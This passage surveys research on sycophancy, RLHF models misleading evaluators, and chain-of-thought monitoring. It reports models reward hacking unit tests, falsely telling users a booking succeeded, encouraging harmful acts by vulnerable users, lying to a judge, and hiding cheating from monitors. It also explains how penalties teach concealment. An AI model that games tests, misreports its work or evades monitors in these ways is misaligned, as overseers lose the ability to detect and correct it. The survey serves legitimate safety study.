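Results were mixed on whether models learn sycophancy from human preferences. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest, the assistant less often agreed with users' wrong suggestions or repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Over the course of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, it repeated those mistakes more often, and its praise became more biased toward users' stated opinions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started.

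### What was there before the raters

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model will increase agreement with false beliefs. Their ideal trained model follows the same rule as the simplified rounds of training in the previous section, applied to single answers, with r for an answer's reward and β for the strength of the training. If a share p of the answers agreed with the user's false belief beforehand, that share changes by

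p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among answers that agree, m₀ is the average among answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement grows only if m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is twice as large, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 33% of the time, but a model that agreed 1% of the time would only reach about 2%. So the same biased reward adds many more agreeing answers when the model was already inclined to agree.

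The bias in the reward comes from the raters, but it does not simply follow the majority. Reward models usually treat the difference between two answers' rewards as the log-odds that people will prefer one to the other. When training is weak, the bias depends on the average of those log-odds over pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject an absurd agreeing answer by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average comes out slightly against agreement. The reward model will then favour correction, even though raters chose agreement in most comparisons.

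Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The same reward model can therefore increase or decrease sycophancy depending on the question, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results.

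This leaves open where the starting share p comes from. The best study of that question so far is *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the rest had had one or more later stages of training. The researchers gave every model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

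In one test, each question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already shifted towards the option named, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made 200 such comparisons between base models and the finished models built on them, and the direction of the effect matched in 196. Deference to these claims evidently comes from training on human text. It may not count as sycophancy, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

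In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or naming an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. The later versions changed their answers more often than their base models did, and the finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly.

The models' tendency to back down had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates example answers and nobody scores its own attempts, and before any training on preferences between answers. Imitating polite assistants therefore seems to be enough to teach a model to back down. The next stage, which does use preferences, made models in the Tülu 3 family back down less and those in the OLMo 2 family back down more. Human approval could still have had an indirect effect, because the example answers may come from models that raters had shaped.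 Most of the models were small by current standards and none reasoned before answering, so newer systems may behave differently.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy" because, among people, it means calculated insincerity for gain, which assumes a motive. They also complain that researchers who find sycophancy in models do not test how people perceive the answers. This seems fair, since a model that backs down has changed its answer but has not necessarily tried to please anyone.

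### Convincing wrong answers

Persuasion is easier to establish, because researchers can check whether people trying to find the right answer end up with the wrong one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of work by human evaluators. In the first task, a model got a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

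Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to simulate a hurried person. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming model was therefore trained on simulated human judgement, although real people evaluated the programs afterwards.

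Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The figures below are percentages before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
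|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, ChatbotArena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators in the first row chose between two options and were right less than half the time. The students put slightly more effort into the later programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests.

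The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones were convincing. In one case after RLHF, the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument. After RLHF, it argued consistently and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Even wrong ones could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first.

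Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, rather than on an imperfect judge's approval. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This experiment comes close to comparing a persuadable judge with an impartial score, which would help settle whether the reputational account is right.

But the experiment has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that it cut the passages short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models never received the passage at all, so they could not check answers against it.

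Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the ChatbotArena reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The model had learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since evaluators in earlier studies had not read the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions none of this.

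The rerun covers only one of the three setups, and no people judged the new arguments. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall, and nobody knows whether the arguments had become more persuasive. They did not retrain the programming model. For that setup, they found only that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

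The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads evaluators, but not the measurement showing that these evaluators were misled. A narrower finding remains, and it bears more directly on the argument from reputation. Reward improved the model's argument when the model could not find the right answer and its judge could not check, but improved the answer when both could read the passage. The argument from reputation requires, among other things, that judges rely on the model's account and that this account be easier to produce than good work.

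The model picked the same letter 98% of the time, so it was not choosing based on the passage, and the argument it gave did not produce the choice. By the definition used here, this meets most of the requirements for self-justification. It does not involve misconduct, because the model was defending a guess and the task had told it to provide an argument.

### When users are the judges

Companies can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who are cheaper than paid raters and have more at stake in the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of reward. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment. He and his co-authors accept that models have an incentive to mislead people whose feedback trains them, and question only how far that experiment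 shows it happening.) The researchers had other language models play the users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on their ratings over several rounds.

In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the failure. After training, the assistant often told them the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if nothing had happened and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the assistant learned to provide it.

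Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant could identify these users from background details, such as a hint that the person was gullible. It learned to give them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had designed, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

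Filtering the training data helped in some scenarios and backfired in others. When a second model removed harmful conversations before each round of training, the booking assistant stopped claiming false successes, which were no longer rewarded. It instead became better at discouraging people from travelling, a less obvious way of hiding the failure.

The failed booking is part of the assistant's own conduct, unlike an answer about a passage, so this experiment is closer to the case of the bookkeeper's dinner. But the assistant covers up the failure and does not argue that it was acceptable. The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers concede that some of their simulated users are unrealistic, and they base their argument on the 2% result, which requires only a few real users to behave that way.

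Five months later, a version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

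The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

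The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, but none of the tests the company required before deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the update. That trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward came from, and a model that had learned to earn those ratings would do well.

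The episode is more realistic evidence than the experiments because it involved a widely used product and real users. It is also less precise, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison with and without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The model flattered users, sometimes dangerously, but neither account describes it defending something it had done.

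### Reasons for harmful advice

The clearest justifications from this period come from a smaller part of the work by Williams and colleagues. They took a model that had learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. One aim was to test whether reasoning would make the model reconsider, and it almost never did.

In its scratchpad, the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. It did so even in scenarios that Williams and colleagues designed to make that excuse as hard as possible, and it sometimes misread the scenario to make the excuse fit. When they gave the same user a more independent character, both the advice and the reasoning changed. When they asked for an explanation only after the reply, the model argued that the reply was harmless. They named the pattern "RL-induced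 motivated reasoning", after Kunda's work on people.

The reasons the model wrote for its harmful advice fit the definition of self-justification better than anything else in these studies. The model had written no reasoning during training, so it learned to give the harmful advice without these reasons, though they may have influenced a particular reply once it began writing them down.

It is much less clear that approval produced the excuses. The simulated users rated only the replies, not the scratchpad. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model had absorbed the justifications it gave users and carried them into its private reasoning, which would make the excuses a by-product of persuading users. A conflict between two kinds of training would also explain them. Llama had first learned to refuse such requests and was then rewarded for encouraging them, and Festinger would expect a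 person in that position to make excuses whether or not anyone was watching. Williams and colleagues did not count the excuses before and after training or train a copy whose reward did not depend on a user's reaction, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. They discuss selected examples and warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply. Later experiments on models that learn to reason during training have measured the effect more carefully.

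When the researchers confronted the model about treating vulnerable users differently, it tended either to refuse to continue or to admit that it had adapted its answers to the person. Such an admission would normally suggest that the model did not believe its excuses. It is weaker evidence from a language model, because Claude 1.3, when challenged, also admitted to mistakes it had not made.

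## Penalising bad thoughts: experiments with chain-of-thought monitors from March 2025

Williams and colleagues found a model writing excuses in a scratchpad that nobody had graded. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they did grade a model's reasoning. They had a second model read the chain of thought for signs of cheating and lowered the reward whenever it found some. The model in training then cheated less, but almost all the cheating that remained went undetected.

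### What the monitor caught

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, two of the company's early models trained to reason at length before answering. In each task, the agent received a partly written program and instructions to make all the unit tests pass. It alternated between writing a chain of thought and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file.

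The model often found that it could pass without writing the missing code. In one attempt, it wrote in its chain of thought that it could define a function to skip every test, then added the function to the project. In other places it was blunter, writing phrases like "Let's hack". Two hacks spread to nearly all the training tasks. Each time, the staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed the hack, and the rate of hacking fell sharply.

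To catch cheating automatically, the researchers gave GPT-4o a simple prompt and had it read the agent's work. One version of this monitor saw only the agent's actions, meaning its edits and commands. The other also saw the chain of thought and was far more effective, catching nearly everything the first version caught and many hacks it missed. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as agents take on more complicated work. A planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code, but much easier to catch if the agent writes in its chain of thought that it is about to plant one.

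Up to this point, the agent had no incentive to hide its plans, because its reward depended on the tests and not on what it wrote in its chain of thought.

### What the penalty changed

In the next experiment, the agent lost reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. This monitor read only the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to study supervision of the reasoning by itself.

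The penalised agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty. But it still learned to cheat, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating. OpenAI concluded that light pressure on the chain of thought can make a model more capable and better behaved, while strong pressure can teach it to hide its intent. A developer will struggle to tell when a model has started hiding its intent, because the monitor stops flagging cheating whether the model has improved or is concealing it.

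The penalty has this effect because of what it measures. In simplified form, an attempt earns

R = T − λ·M(c)

where T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, c is the chain of thought, M(c) is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty term doesn't contain the edit to the test file. Two attempts that make the same dishonest edit earn different rewards if only one of them mentions it, and an attempt with bland reasoning escapes the penalty whatever the agent does next.

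The penalty can still reduce cheating, because writing down a plan often leads to carrying it out. Training that makes written plans less common also reduces the cheating that depends on them, but it doesn't affect cheating that can happen without a written plan.

A made-up example shows how the same penalty can produce both the gain and the hidden hacking. Suppose honest repair passes the tests half the time and hacks always pass. The monitor flags every hack whose plan appears in the chain of thought and nothing else, and each flag subtracts 1 from the reward. The average rewards are 0.5 for honest repair, 0 for a hack with a stated plan and 1 for a hack with an unstated plan. The table applies the simplified update from the earlier section to these rewards, with η = 1. The last column shows how common honest repair would be without a penalty.

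| Rounds | Honest repair | Hack, plan stated | Hack, plan unstated | Honest repair without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 8 | 52% | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 12 | 13% | under 1% | 87% | under 1% |

After four rounds the penalty looks like a success, since honest work has risen to 83%, whereas without the penalty it would have fallen to 17%. After twelve rounds, the penalised model is still slightly more honest than the unpenalised one, but the monitor flags almost none of its hacks. The example exaggerates, because nothing in it limits how much the unstated hack can grow, and OpenAI's agent may not have gone that far.

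A bigger penalty hardly helps. Doubling it raises the share of honest work after eight rounds from 52.0% to 52.4%, because the heavier penalty falls only on hacks that were already disappearing. In general, honest repair outscores the unstated hack only if

λ(q − f) > 1 − s

where q is the chance that the monitor flags such a hack, f is the chance that it wrongly flags an honest repair, and s is the share of honest attempts that succeed. If the bland reasoning before a hack looks just like the reasoning before a repair, q equals f and no penalty is large enough. If the monitor could also see the edits, and caught 60% of these hacks with no false alarms, a penalty of 1 would do.

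The inequality also suggests that the gain should last longest on easy tasks, where s is close to 1 and cheating adds little reward.

### Silence or excuses?

OpenAI published one attempt by each agent. The unpenalised agent was the one that planned to skip every test. The penalised agent was working on a program in which a counter went up when a test expected it to stay at zero. In its chain of thought, the agent considered several possible causes, found the right one and proposed a repair, then added the alternative "or test adapted to behavior". It then deleted the check, so the test passed whatever the counter did.

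Apart from the hint in those last few words, the reasoning reads like ordinary debugging, with no mention of cheating and no argument that removing the check would be acceptable. It is close to sanitised reasoning, but the hint keeps it from being a pure example.

The agent's excuse is in the code, where it replaced the check with a comment saying that the counter might be 0 or 1 depending on the implementation and that it was adjusting the expectation. The invented coding assistant did almost exactly the same thing when it rewrote a failing test and called it out of date.

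The penalty probably did not produce the comment. The monitor read only the chain of thought, so it could not have rewarded an excuse written in the code. The unpenalised agent also gave a reason in its edit, in a message saying that it was skipping the tests because one component was unimplemented. That is a poor reason, since the task was to finish a partly written program. OpenAI chose these two attempts as illustrations, so they can't show how common such remarks were or whether the penalty changed their number.

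The penalty met the four conditions for reputational pressure set out earlier, but it mostly led to silence about misconduct rather than justifications for it. In the charity example, the treasurer already had a receipt for the dinner when she asked about it, so the bookkeeper had to explain it. OpenAI's monitor asked no questions and had no evidence of an edit unless the agent mentioned it, so an agent that defended an edit would have exposed it.

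If that is right, excuses should become more useful when the monitor can see the edit and can accept reasons for it. Such a monitor would be realistic, because tests are sometimes wrong and programmers have to change them. Penalising models with such a monitor would be a better test than OpenAI's experiment of whether training teaches models to justify themselves.

### What the activations still held

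OpenAI ran its experiments on its own models and systems, which outsiders could not inspect. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports reproducing the effect on open models, using a reward that combined task success with a monitor's verdict. These models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

The replication used two environments where the model could earn reward by cheating. The first drew on a standard collection of short programming problems, which have honest solutions. In the second, called Largest Island, the model could earn reward only by hacking. A penalty on the reasoning cannot push the model towards honest work there, because honest work earns nothing. Obfuscation in the first environment is the more worrying result, because the model could have earned the reward honestly.

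The researchers also tried to detect hacking from the models' activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text and uses to produce the next piece. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples so that a high total indicates hacking and a low one indicates honest work. Probes applied to activations from the reasoning had high recall, meaning that they caught most of the hacks, even after the models had learned to fool the monitor that read the text.

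Recall alone can overstate how well the probe works, because a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. The probe's usefulness to a developer depends on how often it also flags honest work. Still, the result suggests that the penalty removed information about the hack from the text but left much of it in the activations.

If the activations already distinguish hacks from honest attempts while the model is still reasoning, concealment better explains why the chain of thought became bland. It is then less likely that the model had stopped representing the coming hack as it reasoned and came to the edit as if by accident.

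It does not rule out self-deception as von Hippel and Trivers described it, in which someone holds the truth unconsciously and a false belief consciously. A defender of that view could treat the chain of thought as the conscious part and the activations as the unconscious part, and would then expect exactly these probe results. *When Monitors Fail* also reports that hacking makes the activations during the reasoning differ more from those during the answer. This might remind readers of Kurzban's separate modules, but modules that share little information need not contradict each other, and a model can represent its reasoning and its answer differently without believing anything false.

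The word "knows" in the title is stronger than a probe can support. A probe might be responding to features that accompany hacking but that the model does not treat as wrong, such as a hard problem or a certain style of code. To find evidence of self-deception, researchers would need to show that the model represents an edit as legitimate even when it has evidence that the edit is not. A probe for whether the model treats an edit as acceptable would come closer to showing this than one that distinguishes hacks from repairs. So far, omission explains the results without assuming that the model holds a false belief.

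Developers who trust a probe may be tempted to include its output in the reward, which Carlsmith warned could favour sincere false beliefs. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that tried this, with mixed results. In some, models kept misbehaving after the probe stopped detecting it. In others, by Taufeeque and colleagues, training produced honest behaviour when the penalty was strong enough and a second penalty kept the model close to its original state. A model that evades a probe has not necessarily acquired a false belief, since its activations may represent the same information in another form.

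Zhou and Tao also measured how little a developer can learn from a monitor that raises no alarm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The most common hack was code that output the answer to the visible test and solved nothing else. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because a model that is going to cheat in this way can settle at once. These two monitors did not look for talk of cheating.

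Each monitor had three training runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero, which a developer would take for success. But hacks made up between 9% and 16% of the answers in three runs and between 88% and 94% in the other three. Only the hidden tests could reveal this difference, because training had never used them.

### Advice to developers

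OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong supervision of the chain of thought in their most advanced models and treat even light supervision with extreme caution. Because unrestricted reasoning may be unfit to show to users, it suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the text for them, leaving the original unchanged for the monitor.

Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Baker was one of its senior authors, so it is not an independent verdict on his experiments. The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability falls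 during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper does not call for a ban on training against the chain of thought, though readers often think it does.

They say a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model dramatically safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They also worry that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods. OpenAI's own results give some support to supervising the reasoning, since the penalised agent did cheat less.

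Kaufmann and colleagues, whom Zhou and Tao cite, draw a finer distinction between rewards on the reasoning that are aligned with the outcome reward, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. A penalty for admitting to a hack conflicts with an outcome reward that the hack earns, and in such cases the model can stop discussing the unwanted behaviour but continue it. If a developer had already fixed the tests so that the hack failed, there would be no conflict and less need for the penalty.

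Korbak and colleagues also list less direct pressures. If people who rate answers can see the chain of thought, the reward model may learn their preference for tidy reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can change the other. Repairing the environments might also add pressure. If a developer uses the monitor to find hacks, fixes the bugs behind them and trains a new model, the hacks that survive will be those that the monitor did not find. OpenAI's repairs could have had some of this effect, although no single agent lost reward for what it wrote.

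Penalising reasoning directly is dangerous, but leaving it unpenalised does not make it reliable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that a monitor flagged only 18% of hacks after training that graded just the output. Korbak and colleagues also ask whether models that know about a monitor would be harder to monitor, and call for tests.

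Their request for published measurements has been partly met. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 against five indicators, including how faithful the reasoning is and how many harmful actions get past the monitor. No company had reported all five, but each indicator had been reported by at least one.

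### When a model has to think in writing

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misconduct. The first is that a model may tend to reason aloud even when it doesn't need to, as OpenAI's agent did when it announced its hacks. Training can easily change this tendency. The second is that the model may be unable to do the task without reasoning aloud, and this is much harder to train away.

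The second reason comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later pieces of text, but not back down to an earlier layer. To build on the result of a full pass, the model has to write something and read it back in. A long enough series of steps must therefore go through the written text. However, people may not understand that text, and the incriminating steps may not be among those the model has to write.

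Scott Emmons, who had proved the earlier result about deception in RLHF, tested this idea with colleagues at about the same time in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, report that monitoring in those tests was perfect or nearly perfect when the models needed the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued that the earlier failures came from tasks the models could do without writing out their reasoning, where the chain of thought might rationalise an answer the model had already reached internally.

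This can be reconciled with OpenAI's experiment. Deleting a check from a test takes one short edit, and an agent that has made such edits many times in training may no longer need to plan them. The penalty could then remove the plan from the agent's reasoning without stopping the hack. An attack that took dozens of dependent steps would be harder to carry out without written planning. This is only a plausible reading, because OpenAI did not measure whether its agent needed the reasoning to cheat.

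Bürger and colleagues show that necessity is a weaker safeguard than Emmons's results suggest. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. Then they removed one fact at a time, sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought and checked how often the answer was still correct. If a model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

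For the main model, Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. The model could not have reached these answers before writing its chain of thought, so it was not rationalising answers it already had.

In a second test, the researchers examined at what stage the fact influenced the answer. They took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which the fact shifted without being mentioned there.

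A late rationalisation resembles the bookkeeper's excuse, while reasoning shifted by a factor the model doesn't mention is closer to the motivated reasoning that Kunda described. The comparison is loose because the model had no evident stake in any diagnosis. Even so, a monitor that checks only for false excuses would miss this kind of bias.

Bürger and colleagues studied harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. They still expect monitoring to work when the misconduct itself requires long, dedicated reasoning, provided that training has not penalised the text, the model has little control over what it writes, and people can read the result. Emmons's experiments probably fell into this category. How much misconduct falls into it depends on which tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that this range of tasks "is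 greatly expanded" for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

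## Reasoning that hides misconduct without being graded, 2025–2026

In 2025, a group of researchers found in tests on small puzzles that a model's reasoning often changed even when the monitor graded only the output, meaning the answer or action that follows the reasoning. OpenAI's experiment that March had seemed to leave this kind of grading as a safe option for developers, because the model would have no reason to tidy up a chain of thought that the monitor didn't see.

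Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a puzzle. The model read descriptions of objects, such as a "shiny metal cube", and was told which ones had set off a detector. It then had to work out whether a new object would. It reasoned first, then gave its answer with a brief explanation. The researchers penalized explanations that contained the word "detector". They did not penalize the reasoning, but in some runs the word disappeared from there too.

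The detector puzzle gives the model nothing to hide, so the researchers also tested a case of cheating with Largest Island, the puzzle mentioned earlier. The model has to submit the size of the largest connected block of 1s in a grid, but the researchers had secretly added a random number to the answer the checking program expects. The model could pass only by hacking, either by editing the program or by reading the altered answer from a variable called "ground truth" in its code. When the researchers penalised that phrase in the output, the model almost stopped using it in its reasoning too, but it kept reading the variable and passed as often as before.

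A model might replace a banned phrase with a synonym, so the researchers also tried a broader penalty. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether the model was talking about reading the checking program. The judge saw only the short explanation that came with each command, not the command or the reasoning. The model then mentioned reading the program less often in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most attempts, it told the judge it could not read the code while reading it in the same turn. Models trained without the penalty did not do this.

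The model lied in the text that the judge read and said less in the rest. An excuse would have exposed the misconduct, and the model offered none.

Both word penalties produced the effect at the first attempt, although the judge's instructions took a few tries. The judge's penalty lowered the pass rate by 11 percentage points compared with runs without a penalty. Part of that gap may come from slower learning, since a run four times as long passed 87% of the time, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter runs.

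### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, attributes the effect to two mechanisms, the first of which is generalisation. Because one network writes both the reasoning and the output, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make all its text look safe, including its reasoning.

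The second mechanism would operate even if the model treated its reasoning and its output as separate kinds of writing. The output depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so if the reasoning discusses the cheat, the explanation in the output is more likely to mention it and lose reward. Reasoning that leaves out the cheat tends to lead to an explanation that also omits it, and training then reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

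Suppose the judge flags the output with probability u after frank reasoning and v after clean reasoning, and each flag costs λ. Let d be the amount by which clean reasoning lowers the chance of completing the task. On average, clean reasoning then earns more than frank reasoning by

λ(u − v) − d

Clean reasoning earns 0.6 more per attempt with the invented values u = 0.7, v = 0.1, λ = 1 and d = 0, even though nobody grades the reasoning. Under the simplified update used earlier, with η = 1, its share of attempts would grow from 5% to 51% after five rounds and to over 95% after ten.

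In real training, u would not stay at 0.7, because the model also learns to write clean explanations after frank reasoning. Once it can do that reliably, u equals v and clean reasoning no longer has an advantage. How far clean reasoning spreads depends on whether the model learns it faster than it learns to write clean explanations after frank reasoning. If d is zero, the reward does not bring frank reasoning back afterwards.

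The term d explains why some misconduct should be harder to hide in this way. If a model cannot cheat without writing out a plan, it loses the task reward by keeping its reasoning clean, and a large enough d outweighs the penalty on the output. This fits Emmons and colleagues' finding that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the reasoning. Reading one variable from a file, by contrast, needs very little planning.

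### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

The paper also introduces two remedies. It reports that, compared with regular training, they can improve monitorability or task performance without worsening the other.

One way to block generalisation is to split the work between two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the output. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed a version of this. When the researchers tried a simplified form on the detector puzzle, the word "detector" sometimes remained in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. On Largest Island with the judge, training two models took about 30% longer for the same number of attempts. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the computation of a single model, and a smaller face would reduce the computation needed.

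Two networks do not by themselves block the second mechanism. If the mind receives the full reward, it still earns more when its reasoning leads the face to write something clean. A developer can prevent this by letting the output penalty adjust only the output, which researchers call reward targeting. In terms of the policy-gradient formula, with T for the task reward and M for the judge's flag, the adjustment becomes

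E[ T · Σ(reasoning) ∇ log π + (T − λM) · Σ(output) ∇ log π ]

Reward targeting trains the reasoning tokens only on task success. But when a single network produces both the reasoning and the output, penalising the output still changes parameters that the reasoning uses, so reward targeting alone does not stop the penalty's effects from generalising to the reasoning.

Neither approach makes the output honest. A face could learn to write that it never read the answer while the mind's reasoning shows that it did. Both approaches still help a developer who monitors the reasoning, but not a user who sees only the output. Other methods, such as rewarding a model for confessing, are intended to address that problem.

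### Hiding on unfamiliar tasks

Models in use face many tasks they never trained on, so it matters whether a habit of hiding one kind of cheating carries over to others. Another group of researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. Each of the four tasks had a different leak: a grader's incorrect scores, the user's opinion, a narrow set of tests that a faulty program happened to pass, or the fact that a corrupt choice would benefit the user. The researchers instructed the models to ignore the leak but rewarded them for choosing the answer it favoured.

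After reasoning, the model wrote a summary for the user. In some runs, an overseer, also a language model, took away reward when the reasoning revealed that the model had used the leak. In the other runs, the overseer took away reward when the summary revealed the leak's use, and the reasoning was not graded. The researchers trained the model on three of the four tasks, mixed with 800 ordinary exam questions, then tested it on the fourth task and a set of medical questions.

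Under both kinds of penalty, models kept using the leak in tasks they had not trained on, without revealing this in their reasoning. The summary penalty was stricter, so the results can't show which kind of grading does more harm.

In one medical question, the user believed essential oils were the right treatment for a burn. A model that had been penalized only for its summaries wrote reasoning full of confusion about basic first aid, then chose the oils. The researchers call this feigned uncertainty and consider it the most believable of the three styles they saw. The second style was empty talk, such as remarks on the question's grammar. The third looked like normal work on the problem but kept arriving at the leaked answer.

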